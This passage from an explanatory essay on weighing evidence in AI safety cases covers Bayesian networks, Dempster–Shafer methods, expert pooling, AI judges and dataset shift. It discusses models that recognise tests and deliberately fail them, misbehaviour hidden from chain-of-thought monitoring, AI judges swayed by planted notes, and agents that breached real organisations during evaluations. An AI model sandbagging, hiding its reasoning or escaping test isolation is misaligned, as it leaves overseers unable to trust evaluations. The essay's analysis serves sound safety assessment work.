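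Now suppose the errors have a common cause. Of the models with the ability, 20% recognise the tests and deliberately fail them all. The other 80% try their best and fail each test 12.5% of the time. A capable model still has a 30% chance of failing any one test (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125), so one result is as informative as before, but five results are much less informative because a capable model now has a 20% chance of failing all five.

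| Tests failed | Probability that the ability is absent, independent errors | Probability that the ability is absent, shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 77% |
| 2 | 92% | 82% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 83% |
| Any larger number | Approaches 100% | Never above 83.3% |

A model that lacks the ability and a model that hides it both fail every test, so more failures can't distinguish them. The formula for overlapping cues in the previous section has a similar ceiling, but a reviewer can easily miss this one because the tests will look independent if the developer's past data doesn't include the 20% of models that hide the ability. To get past 83%, the reviewer needs evidence that deliberate failure would not affect in the same way, such as test results after training the model with a method that makes it perform at its best.

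Likelihood ratios also show when a linear rule is exactly right. If the errors are independent, taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

log(odds after) = log(odds before) + log(LR₁) + log(LR₂) + … + log(LRₙ)

Here each LR is the likelihood ratio of one result. A result's weight depends on how well it discriminates between a true claim and a false one, so equal weights are correct if all the results discriminate equally well. The rule adds the support from each result rather than averaging probabilities. If five failed tests each justify a probability of 77%, their average is also 77%, but together they justify 99.8% if their errors are independent and 83% with the shared cause. Averaging probabilities is therefore a reasonable approximation when tests largely repeat each other, but it is too cautious when they don't.

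Reviewers would still have to supply the likelihoods, which the reviewers of Google DeepMind's case declined to do. But asking how a capable model could have produced the same results would help reviewers notice a shared cause.

### Bayesian networks

The example of the model that hides its ability is a small Bayesian network. To build one, a person lists the claims and events, draws arrows from causes to their effects, and supplies a table of probabilities for each item given its direct causes. The user then enters what happened, and software applies Bayes' theorem to update every other probability. In the example, entering five failed tests would lower the probability of the dangerous ability from 50% to 17% and raise the probability that the model is hiding it from 10% to 17%. If the model did have the ability, it would therefore almost certainly be failing the tests deliberately.

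Bloomfield and Rushby use a network for claims with complicated dependencies. In their example, a program has passed its tests, but the specification or the test oracle (the standard for deciding whether an output is correct) might be wrong. An error in the specification makes errors in both the program and the oracle more likely. They found that the oracle was a weak point and that checking whether the specification was clear enough to test would help. They say the probabilities were "plucked from the air" and that the value of such a model lies in trying out different assumptions.

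The example also shows how hard it is to check a network by eye. Bloomfield and Rushby report that an incorrect program would pass its tests about 33% of the time. That figure cannot come from their printed tables, in which an incorrect program never has more than a 30% chance of passing. The printed numbers give about 14%. A reader would have to rebuild part of the network to find this discrepancy, whereas anyone can check a product of five probabilities. Networks also need many inputs. A claim with five true-or-false causes needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination of true and false causes, unless the builder makes simplifying assumptions.

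Bev Littlewood and David Wright used a Bayesian network to study how much confidence a second line of evidence adds to a first, such as formal verification (a mathematical proof about a program) added to testing. The second line can even reduce confidence, as an invented example shows. Suppose a reviewer is 60% sure that a safeguard is sound and, separately, 90% sure that the system's logs work. A red team attacks the safeguard, and the logs record no break. Working logs would be certain to record no break if the safeguard were sound, and would have a 20% chance of recording none if it were not. Broken logs never record a break. The reviewer's confidence in the safeguard rises from 60% to 84%.

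The reviewer then learns that the logs recorded no alerts during three months of use. Working logs would record no alerts over that period 10% of the time with a sound safeguard and 5% of the time with an unsound one, and broken logs would never record any. On its own, this evidence would have raised confidence from 60% to 66%. After the red-team result, it lowers confidence from 84% to 72%, because the lack of alerts suggests that the logs are broken, in which case the red team may have succeeded without anyone knowing.

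A linear rule can't reproduce this, because it gives a favourable item the same number of points regardless of the other evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby accept networks like Littlewood and Wright's for combining two lines of evidence, but they would prefer a separate theory of what each method can detect. If testing reliably finds one class of faults and static analysis another, a reviewer can check whether the two together cover all the faults that matter. There is no such theory yet for methods such as red-teaming and interpretability.

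### Dempster–Shafer methods

A probability of 50% can mean that there is strong evidence on both sides or hardly any evidence. Dempster–Shafer theory distinguishes these cases. For each source, the assessor divides a total of 1 between "safe", "unsafe" and "either", where "either" is the share the source leaves undecided. A rule then combines the sources to give a belief, which is the combined support for "safe", and a plausibility, which is 1 minus the combined support for "unsafe".

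Suppose an audit gives 0.6 to "safe", 0.1 to "unsafe" and 0.3 to "either", and a red team's report gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Dempster's rule, the original combination method, multiplies each number from the audit by each number from the report. If the two answers agree, or one is "either", the product counts towards the answer that fits both. This gives 0.63 for "safe", 0.11 for "unsafe" and 0.09 for "either". The remaining 0.17 comes from pairs of one "safe" and one "unsafe". The rule discards it and scales up the rest to total 1, which gives "safe" a belief of 0.76 and a plausibility of 0.87.

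The gap between 0.76 and 0.87 is useful because it shows how much uncertainty remains after the evidence is combined. But Dempster's rule assumes independent sources, so it exaggerates the support from overlapping tests, just as multiplying likelihood ratios does. The rule also discards contradictions, which is strange in a safety review. If an audit is clean but a red team breaks the system, the contradiction may be the most important finding. Researchers have proposed many other combination rules, and Bloomfield and Rushby take this as a sign that nobody has settled how to apply the theory.

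### Counterexamples to confidence measures

In a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve published techniques. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, and one used weighted averages. They looked for changes to the inventors' own examples that produced implausible results, and found them for nine techniques. The other three lacked an example that they could reproduce or adapt.

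One counterexample applies a Dempster–Shafer technique to an argument that the developer has dealt with all 21 of a system's hazards. Graydon and Holloway first assumed good evidence for every hazard, then changed it to very poor evidence for one. Finally, they described 19 of the hazards with good evidence as a single hazard, without changing the system or its evidence.

| Version of the argument | Calculated support for the top claim |
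|---|---|
| 21 hazards, good evidence for all | 0.80 |
| 21 hazards, very poor evidence for one | 0.77 |
| The same, with 19 hazards described as one | 0.08 |

A hazard with almost no supporting evidence barely affects the average if enough other hazards are well supported. A developer could therefore hide a serious weakness, without misreporting any evidence, by splitting well-supported hazards into many smaller ones.

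In another technique, the user describes how often a system fails and how severe its failures are, and a network combines the two descriptions. Graydon and Holloway imagined one system whose mild failures were common and whose catastrophic failures were extremely rare, and a second whose catastrophic failures were common and whose mild failures were extremely rare. Based on the listed failures, the second system carried about a million times as much risk. But both systems had the same overall range of frequencies and the same range of severities, so the technique rated them equally safe. No choice of weights could fix this, because the technique had lost the information about which frequency belonged to which severity.

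In a third technique, confidence that a system was safe depended partly on confidence that the list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list from 85% to 0.1%, confidence in safety fell only from 89% to 86%.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method would not produce such results. They assess the logic of an argument before calculating confidence, and at that stage a reviewer would reject a sub-claim with almost no support. They also multiply by confidence in side-claims, including the claim that the hazard list is complete. For the third example, their method gives 76.5% when confidence that the list is complete is 85%, and practically zero when that confidence is 0.1%.

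This reply handles the extreme cases by requiring every sub-claim to be accepted before the average is taken. It works less well if a weak sub-claim is still accepted. Suppose an argument needs 21 sub-claims, and a reviewer accepts them all, with 99% confidence in 20 and 80% in one. The mean is 98%, but the probability that all 21 hold can't exceed 80%, and would be about 65% if they were independent. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the calculation to draw attention to weakly supported claims, but it can do so only if the reviewer looks at the individual figures as well as the overall one.

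Graydon and Holloway found only two attempts to test a technique with people. In the first, 31 master's students assessed arguments on a five-point scale, and the technique's results differed from their assessments by roughly 0.7 to 1.1 points. When students assessed the same argument twice, their answers differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points. The technique therefore matched the students' judgements about as closely as the students matched their own, but nobody knew whether those judgements were correct. The researchers had also used the same answers to set up the technique. The second attempt was a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that a technique would make assessments more accurate and none disagreed. Neither study compared calculated confidence with what later happened to a system.

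### Averages within sub-claims, gates between them

In most safety cases, a linear rule is best used within a single sub-claim that has several parallel indicators. If five red-team exercises all test whether a safeguard holds, a reviewer can group any that overlap and then average the results. A good result in one exercise may reasonably make up for a disappointing one in another, since both are imperfect measures of the same thing. The exception is a result that refutes the sub-claim outright. If one team reliably breaks the safeguard, it doesn't hold, even if the other four teams failed to break it.

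When sub-claims must all hold, the rule should use gates, meaning that each sub-claim must meet a minimum the reviewer sets in advance. A rule that approved any system with a mean above 0.60 would approve the system in the five-sub-claim example, but a minimum of even 0.50 for each sub-claim would block it. The developer can also see from the failed gate what to fix, which in this case is the match between testing and deployment.

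*Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)* (Piran, 2026) proposes a related rule for scoring the advice that language models give when circumstances change. The overall score is the lowest of nine component scores, and critical failures are reported separately so that good scores cannot hide them. In a hypothetical example, the components range from 0.75 to 0.90 and average 0.84, but the overall score is 75 out of 100. Only improving the weakest component can raise it.

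Relying on the lowest score also has limits. Twenty independent sub-claims at 0.95 would all pass a gate at 0.90, yet the probability that all twenty hold is only 36%. A reviewer therefore needs a limit on the total doubt as well as a minimum for each sub-claim. Gates also block some safe systems by mistake. If each of five gates wrongly rejects 5% of safe systems, and these errors are independent, the five together reject 23% of them. Measurement error makes this worse, because the lowest of several uncertain scores is often one that happened to come out too low. In one of Piran's simulations, with two components nearly tied for lowest, this effect lowered the estimated minimum by about half a point out of 100. Averaging several indicators within each sub-claim reduces the error in the score that the gate uses, so averaging and gates work well together.

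Not every sub-claim needs its own gate, because some are alternatives to others. Suppose the developer in the example argues that the system is safe if the dangerous capability is absent, or if the safeguards hold and the monitoring works. The other two sub-claims, about harmful goals and the test setting, must still be true. If all five are independent, the probability that the safeguards hold and the monitoring works is 0.42, and the probability that at least one of the two alternatives holds is 0.88. Multiplying by 0.75 for the absence of harmful goals and 0.30 for the test setting gives 0.20, compared with 0.076 when all five had to be true. The reviewer's five probabilities are the same in both calculations, and the result still cannot exceed the 0.30 for the test setting.

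## Does structuring and pooling expert judgement close the gap?

The reviewer in the invented example put the probability that the test setting matches deployment at 0.30. Another reviewer with the same file might have said 0.60. No rule for combining scores can remove this disagreement, because it is about the scores themselves. Organisations can reduce it by giving experts a set procedure and by pooling several experts' answers. In other fields, both practices have usually improved on a single unaided expert. It is less clear that they do as well as a fixed rule, and neither reliably corrects an error that all the experts share.

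### How much do experts disagree?

Noise is unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. In a noise audit, many professionals judge the same few cases separately, and the auditor measures how much their answers differ. The auditor doesn't need to know the right answers, so an audit is possible even in AI safety, where there are hardly any outcomes to check against.

Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016), in *Noise*, describe audits at two financial firms. About 70 employees at one firm and 50 at the other spent half a day putting dollar values on two to four realistic cases. The noise index for two employees is the difference between their values divided by the average. If one says $600 and the other $1,000, the index is $400 / $800, or 50%. Executives had expected an index of 5% to 10%, but the average was 48% at the first firm and 60% at the second. Employees with at least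 five years' experience disagreed about as much as everyone else. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, reports that at an insurance company the median difference was 55% between underwriters' prices for identical policies and 43% between adjusters' payouts for identical claims.

The index would mislead an auditor of safety reviewers who give probabilities. If two reviewers put the probability of severe harm at 1% and 30%, their index is 187%. If they record the probability of safety instead, as 99% and 70%, the index falls to 34%, though they disagree just as much. Comparing the logarithms of their odds avoids this problem, because the gap is the same size either way.

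Nobody appears to have published a noise audit of AI safety case reviewers, but *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) reports how well two assessors agreed on narrower judgements. They scored 30 instances of security controls from 0 to 3, using the same rubric and the same frozen evidence. Their scores were identical in 60% of instances and differed by more than one level in only one. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how it weighted large disagreements. The assessors disagreed mostly where a document described a practice, such as scanning for vulnerabilities, but the files contained nothing they could inspect to confirm it. Safety case reviewers often have to rely on such unconfirmed descriptions.

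For *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), three experts decided whether to accept, revise or exclude 155 test cases for AI agents. All three chose the same action for 93 of them, again 60%. Chance could explain much of this agreement. If each reviewer independently accepted 80% of the cases, all three would accept about half. Their task was also probably easier than reaching a safety verdict, since they were checking the quality of a test, not predicting what a system would do.

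An experiment on conventional safety engineering comes closer to a real review. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) asked 12 experts how likely a safety function was to fail when needed. The experts answered four times, first after a 20-minute presentation, then after receiving extra information they had individually requested, then after seeing the information everyone else had requested, and finally after a discussion. Three experts doubted the system and gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that it failed at most once in 100 demands. Yet their average failure probability was about 1 in 100, because they placed the remaining 10% of their belief on much higher failure rates.

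A small doubt can account for most of the risk, as in Bloomfield and Rushby's formula, which allows for an argument being wrong. If a reviewer is 99% sure that the chance of severe harm is below 0.1% but says nothing about the other 1%, the risk could be as high as 1.1%. Anyone pooling reviewers' estimates should therefore ask for the overall probability of harm as well as their confidence that it is below some limit.

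Averaging the judgements of four reviewers halves the noise of a single judgement if their errors are independent, because the standard deviation falls with the square root of the number of reviewers. But if all four rely on the same flawed survey, averaging does not reduce the error it introduces.

### Delphi

In a Delphi study, a facilitator collects the experts' separate estimates anonymously, often with reasons, and shows everyone a summary before they revise. After a few rounds, or once the answers stop changing, the facilitator takes the mean or median. Anonymity makes it easier for experts to disagree with a senior colleague and to change their minds without embarrassment.

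Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the controlled experiments in 1999 and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of separate estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. This is a good record, but many of the participants were students answering short factual questions, whereas a safety case takes days to read.

Delphi can do better than an average because experts may know different things. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) describe an extreme case in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*. In a safety version of it, one reviewer knows whether the developer will release version A or B of a model, and another knows whether it will use version A or B of the filter. The system is dangerous only if the versions don't match. Each reviewer alone puts the probability of danger at 50%, so any average of the two is also 50%, although together they know the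 answer. In a Delphi study, they would find it if they exchanged reasons, but exchanging only numbers would not be enough.

Exchanging views also makes experts' errors less independent. If one expert's mistaken argument persuades the rest, the final answers will be close together and wrong. A facilitator should therefore keep the first-round answers, because only they show how much the experts disagreed before they influenced each other.

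### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who have shown they can judge their own uncertainty. The analyst writes calibration questions from the experts' field, with answers that the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts don't. For each question, an expert typically gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The experts answer the questions of real interest in the same way.

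Each expert then gets two scores. Statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would fit the true answers at least this badly by chance. Informativeness measures how narrow the expert's ranges are compared with a broad background range. The weight is the product of the two, or zero if statistical accuracy is below a cut-off:

weight ∝ statistical accuracy × informativeness

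Suppose there are ten calibration questions. Expert A's ranges miss two of the true values, one above the range and one below, and the other eight are split evenly above and below A's medians. Expert B's ranges miss six, three above and three below, and the other four are also split evenly. The usual formula gives A a statistical accuracy of 0.83 and B about 0.002. B's ranges would have to be hundreds of times as informative as A's for B to get the same weight, so B has practically no influence.

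Most experts are more like B. Across 33 professional studies completed after 2006, 227 of the 320 experts had a statistical accuracy below 0.05, the level at which statisticians conventionally reject a hypothesis. But 25 of the studies had at least one expert with an acceptable score. In the few studies that asked experts to rank each other, the rankings correlated negatively with performance.

Cooke's weights had the best combined score in 26 of the 33 studies, and equal weights in three. Averaging the experts' quantiles, the points that mark the middle and ends of their ranges, did best in the other four. This comparison favours Cooke's weights, because the analysts tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them. Researchers have since set the weights on some of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest. The weights lost some statistical accuracy but still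 had better combined scores than equal weights overall, and their lead grew when researchers used more questions to set them.

Critics have disputed this advantage. In 2008 Robert Clemen tested the model by leaving out one question at a time and found no reliable gain over equal weights. Cooke objected that this test is biased, because leaving out a question that an expert did badly on raises that expert's weight and makes the pooled answer to that question worse. McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregating predictions from experts*, report that more advanced ways of combining human forecasts have shown only marginal improvements over equal weights, although most of the work they cite for this predates the 33 studies.

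Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a good answer. When experts disagree, an equal-weight pool has wide ranges, which the combined score penalises. A company choosing how much stock to order may well want narrower ranges, but a safety reviewer may prefer the wide ones, especially if the pool with narrower ranges leaves out the only expert who took a severe outcome seriously.

Calibration questions for AI reviewers are feasible, because reviewers could forecast how many hours a red team will need to break a filter, or what a new model will score on a hacking test, and learn the answers within weeks. The questions would have to come from the reviewers' own field, because an early study found that performance on general-knowledge questions didn't predict performance in an expert's field. It remains uncertain whether someone who forecasts red-team results well can also estimate the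 probability of a catastrophe.

### Separate scores before an overall verdict

The mediating assessments protocol, by Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony, addresses a different problem. An expert's early overall impression influences how they interpret everything they read afterwards. Under the protocol, the decision-makers list the few assessments the decision should depend on before they see the evidence. They score each one separately, if possible with different people working on each, and compare the case with similar past cases instead of using words such as "strong". At the final meeting they discuss the assessments one at a time. Nobody gives an overall judgement until that discussion is finished, and the judgement need not equal the average of the scores.

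Kahneman had used the same idea in the 1950s to redesign interviews for Israeli army recruits. The interviewers scored six traits separately, then closed their eyes and gave an overall rating. By his account, the sum of the six scores predicted recruits' later performance much better than the old interviews had, and the overall rating did about as well as the sum. The interviewers' intuition therefore matched an equal-weight rule once they had scored the traits separately. This is a single example, reported by the man who designed it, and a recruit's strengths can make up for weaknesses, while a strong sub-claim often can't make up for a weak one. A safety reviewer who scored five sub-claims separately might still form an overall impression close to the mean score, so the protocol needs the gates described in the previous section.

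Structured professional judgement, which psychologists use to assess the risk of violence, also leaves the last step to the expert. With the HCR-20, a widely used guide, an assessor rates 20 factors, such as past violence, current symptoms and future living conditions. The assessor then considers which factors matter for this person and gives a final rating of low, moderate or high risk without using a formula.

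The evidence that this last step adds accuracy is weak. In 2009 Karl Hanson and Kelly Morton-Bourgon pooled studies of reoffending by sexual offenders and found that structured professional judgement was more accurate than unaided judgement but less accurate than statistical tools. The advantage Viljoen and colleagues found for risk assessment tools also concerns the tools' total scores, which a fixed rule produces. Assessors may still need the final step for things a total cannot provide, such as a plan for preventing violence. Likewise, a reviewer's written explanation may help a developer fix a system even if a simple rule would have predicted the system's safety equally well.

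### Turning several probabilities into one

Suppose three reviewers put the probability of unacceptable harm at 1%, 5% and 30%. The linear pool is their average:

p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

This gives 12%. The alternative is to convert each probability to odds, p / (1 − p), and take the geometric mean:

pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

The three reviewers' odds are 0.0101, 0.0526 and 0.4286. Their product is about 0.000228, and its cube root is 0.061. This converts to a probability of 0.061 / 1.061, or about 5.8%. If the developer's limit were 10%, the system would fail under the linear pool but pass under the geometric mean of odds.

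| Reviewers' probabilities of harm | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 5%, 30% | 12% | 5.8% |
| 0.01%, 5%, 30% | 11.7% | 1.3% |
| 0.0001%, 0.01%, 1% | 0.34% | 0.01% |

In the second row, the least worried reviewer's estimate is a hundred times lower than in the first. The linear pool hardly changes, while the geometric mean of odds falls by more than three-quarters. If that reviewer said exactly zero, the geometric mean would be zero whatever the other two thought. The choice between the two methods matters more for rare harms. In the third row, their results differ by a factor of about 34. For small probabilities that differ this much, the linear pool is roughly the highest estimate divided by the number of reviewers.

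The linear pool is the right calculation if exactly one reviewer's assessment is correct and each reviewer is equally likely to be the one. The geometric mean of odds treats every reviewer's log-odds as a noisy estimate of the same quantity and averages them. This makes sense if the reviewers broadly agree on how harm could happen but interpret the evidence differently, and less sense if one of them has thought of a route to harm that the others missed.

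Each method also has a useful property that the other lacks. Suppose new evidence arrives that all three reviewers consider ten times as likely if the system is safe as if it is unsafe. The geometric mean of odds gives the same result, 0.6%, whether they update before or after pooling. The linear pool gives 1.6% if they update first and 1.3% if they pool first.

The linear pool, by contrast, gives the same total risk however the harms are divided. Suppose two reviewers each see a 10% chance of harm from one of two causes that can't both occur. One reviewer assigns 1% to a cyberattack and 9% to a biological attack, and the other does the reverse. The linear pool gives 5% for each cause and 10% in total. The geometric mean of odds gives 10% if it pools the totals, but only about 6% if it pools each cause and adds the results. A developer could therefore lower the risk calculated this way by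 listing harms separately. Neyman and Roughgarden cite a proof that the linear pool is the only method that both keeps any probability on which all the experts agree and bases its result for an event only on the probabilities they give that event.

The linear pool is known to spread probability too widely when experts hold different evidence. McAndrew and colleagues describe a proof that this makes it miscalibrated even if each expert's forecast is well calibrated. One remedy is extremizing, which moves the average further from the prior, the estimate one would make without the experts' evidence. If the prior is 2% and the average is 12%, extremizing by a factor of 1.5 gives 17%. If the prior is 20% instead, it gives 8%. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that extremizing can improve the worst-case result if each extra expert tends to add less than the one before. With three experts, a plain average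 guarantees at least 52% of the improvement over the prior that someone with all their evidence could achieve, and extremizing raises this guarantee to almost 60%.

But they also show that the average should not be extremized if the experts' information fully overlaps. Reviewers who have all read the same safety case have nearly the same information, and they have no agreed prior for a new kind of AI system, so they have little reason to extremize.

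McAndrew and colleagues found no agreement on a best method. For severe harms, the linear pool seems a better default than the geometric mean of odds, because one overconfident reviewer can't cancel a serious warning. However, it also gives one alarmist a lot of influence. If the most worried reviewer in the example said 90% instead of 30%, the linear pool would rise from 12% to 32%, while the geometric mean of odds would rise from 5.8% to about 14%. The decision-maker should therefore see the individual estimates and reasons next to the pooled figure. Pooling estimates of each sub-claim before combining them through the argument is also safer, since an overall figure can hide a disagreement about one sub-claim.

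### Language models as experts

Researchers have begun to use these procedures to estimate risks from AI. In 2025 SaferAI, a nonprofit, published nine risk models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. It used a Delphi study with human experts, along with language models acting as experts, to estimate how an AI model's score on hacking tests would affect factors such as an attack's chance of success. These estimates connect the test score to actual harm, which a capability test alone does not do. But the connection depends on how accurate the experts' estimates are, and there are few attacks to check them against.

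Barrett and colleagues ran a Delphi study with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, instead of human experts. They gave the copies 40 different roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the copies' probability estimates fell below ten percentage points, or after five rounds. They then averaged the estimates, giving more weight to copies whose estimates had varied less from round to round.

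The validation used 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had been online only since December 2023, after the model's training data ended. The simulated experts were better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasts, even though the human forecasters could use later news. However, a forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 35 of 100 events happen, a forecaster who says 35% every time is perfectly calibrated. The model's estimates were also less extreme than the human forecasts, and differed most from them on fast-moving political and organisational questions.

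Barrett and colleagues then asked the simulated experts about eight defeaters to a cyber safety case. Seven received probabilities between 62% and 73%, including the doubts that serious attacks may stay secret and that evaluators may bias their tests under pressure. The eighth, that a model might scheme to get around fine-tuning, received 19%. Over ten runs, the estimates for each defeater had a standard deviation of only four to seven percentage points, so the method is repeatable, but 50 copies of one model will repeat the same mistake. The narrow band for seven different doubts also suggests that the method may not distinguish well between them. Unlike Cooke's model, it rewards experts for consistency rather than accuracy.

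### Language models as judges

A language model can also review the argument itself. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, turned established review criteria into formal rules and had four models apply them to assurance cases (a broader category that includes safety cases) from healthcare, the car industry and computing. The models identified some real problems but also invented others, and their advice was often too general to be useful. Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers were still necessary. The best performers, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1, are now well behind the frontier, so newer models may do better. The study scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, but these scores don't show whether a model can tell a sound safety case from an unsound one.

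Newer AI judges can use tools to check the evidence, but another person's opinion still sways them. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) had four models judge whether AI agents had completed tasks such as moving a database or fixing software. The judges could run code and inspect files, and the researchers knew the right answers. Each judge assessed every task three times without help and three times with a note claiming that a domain expert had reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. Even a casual remark from someone who said they had only skimmed the work overturned about 10%.

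The two Claude models changed their verdicts more often when they had investigated for longer. In 67% to 75% of their harmful reversals, they checked the evidence, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. The two open-weight models more often invented evidence or stopped looking too early. On four of the five sets of tasks, a false claim of failure misled the judges more often than a false claim of success, which is the less dangerous pattern for a safety review. On the fifth set, which covered software repairs, false claims of success misled them more often.

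The researchers tried four remedies with one of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts the note overturned | Wrong verdicts the note corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| Checklist that requires evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| Advice drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Second check of every "fail" verdict | 16% | 29% |

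The one-line instruction prevented most of the harm but also most of the corrections. Suppose the judge would get 80 of 100 verdicts right on its own. Notes contradicting all 100 would reduce this to about 72, and adding the instruction would raise it to about 78. The notes were designed to be wrong every time the judge was right, which is not true of real reviewers. If the earlier opinion came from a reviewer who was usually right, some deference could improve the judge's accuracy.

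People who write safety cases have a similar problem with confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research showing that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case without it. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case wrote down their doubts before any discussion to guard against influencing each other. A developer that uses AI judges could similarly save each judge's verdict before that judge sees any others, then ask a person to examine every later reversal.

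## What happens when evidence changes its meaning or deployment conditions shift?

Fixed rules and expert judgement are both based on past cases, so both become less accurate when new cases stop resembling old ones. Recht notes that Meehl's statistical rules rest on an explicit assertion that the future will be like the past. That assertion is riskier for AI than for parole, because within a few months a developer can replace a model, give it new tools or train it in ways that change how it responds to tests. A fixed rule will keep using a cue that no longer works until somebody changes the rule, whereas a reviewer might notice the problem sooner.

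### Three kinds of change

Dataset shift occurs when the data used to build a rule and the data it is later applied to follow different distributions. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) writes this as P_train(y, x) ≠ P_test(y, x), where x is the cues and y is the outcome. For a safety case, it helps to separate changes in the mix of cases, in the link between cue and outcome, and in the system itself.

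Suppose a filter misses 1% of harmful requests in short chats and 10% in long ones. If nine-tenths of the test requests came from short chats, the overall miss rate in testing was 1.9%. If half of real requests come from long chats, the overall rate rises to 5.5%, although the rate for each type hasn't changed. Statisticians call this kind of change in the mix of inputs covariate shift. A reviewer who knows the miss rate for each type can correct for it by recalculating the average with the new mix.

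The share of bad cases can change too. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of malicious users and 1% of harmless ones. If one user in 1,000 is malicious, about 8% of flagged users are malicious. If the developer opens the system to a wider public and the share rises to one in 100, about 48% of flagged users are malicious. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes how to adjust predictions for such a change with Bayes' theorem. The adjustment works as long as the monitor still flags each group at the same rate as before.

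A change in the link between cue and outcome is harder to deal with. In credit scoring, a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy can change how often borrowers with the same records repay. In AI, a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities becomes much less reassuring once some models underperform on purpose. A cue whose relation to the outcome changes is called non-stationary. *Shift Happens* warns that such changes are generally hard to adapt to, because the relationship has changed in an unknown way.

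Real changes don't always fit one category. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* gives rising wages as an example of covariate shift, since a rule based on income may slowly fail as people earn more. But if the same salary buys less than before, the link between salary and repayment has also changed, and adjusting for the new mix of incomes won't be enough.

The system changes when a developer adds tools, memory, users or permissions. An assistant that summarises office documents might gain access to the internet and a memory that lasts between sessions. The old test results may still be accurate, but they describe a different system. To spot such a change, a reviewer needs a description of what the safety case covers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* found no clear statement of whether the "AI model" included tools,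 long-term memory and guardrails. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" extended to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. If use of the model expanded from one research team to the whole company, a reviewer could not tell from the published case whether the argument still applied.

### How AI tests lose their value

A benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks, saturates when the best models solve nearly all of it. If a model can solve 98% of tasks of a certain kind, its score on 100 of them will vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Scores of 97 and 99 are then almost no evidence of which model is more capable. Faulty tasks can hide a change in capability altogether. If the marking scheme rejects correct answers to ten of the 100 tasks, no model can score above 90 without cheating, so a developer that sets its warning level at 95 would miss the change.

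Results also depend on the test harness, the software that gives a model its tools, time and number of attempts. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task in one attempt has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. If the developer tests with one attempt and users can make ten, the 20% figure is a poor measure of the risk. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that each step from a single model to a larger system to several interacting agents adds sources of variation. In the same report, Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research said it is very difficult to ensure that results give evaluators much information beyond the specific settings they tested.

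The same test results become weaker evidence of safety if models learn to recognise tests. In the earlier example of shared errors, no number of failed tests could raise the probability that a dangerous ability was absent above 83%, because 20% of capable models recognised the tests and failed on purpose. If that share grew to 50%, the maximum would fall to 67%. At 80%, it would be 56%, only slightly above the 50% the reviewer started with.

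The same applies to a clean chain of thought. Suppose one model in ten misbehaves, and 80% of the misbehaving models reveal it in their chain of thought. A model with a clean chain of thought then has about a 2% chance of misbehaving. If only 30% reveal it, the chance is about 7%. A reviewer can detect this change only by checking the chains of thought against other evidence of what the models did.

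Evaluators disagree about how far this has gone. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in an open statement that models' awareness means "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they believe nobody is watching. Mallen thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks to serve long-term goals. These views are compatible, since a model could recognise a test and behave differently without having any long-term plan. But both are expert opinions, and neither includes an estimate of how often an unsafe model would produce a clean result, which a reviewer would need.

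In 2026 developers also learned that some of their tests were less isolated than they had assumed. OpenAI concluded in July that agents it was testing had probably carried out an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. NPR reports that both companies said they were expanding their work with outside evaluators after a series of incidents.

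In a safety case, the assumption that failed would be a side-claim that the test environment has no route to real systems. If that claim is false, the test can cause the harm it was meant to measure. The score may also be misleading, because a model that reaches the outside world might find help the testers didn't intend it to have. No choice of weights would reveal the false claim, because isolation is usually a condition of the test and not one of the cues. A reviewer who reads only the scores would also miss it. A gate that requires someone to verify isolation before each series of tests would address the problem directly.

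### When a simpler rule works better in a new setting

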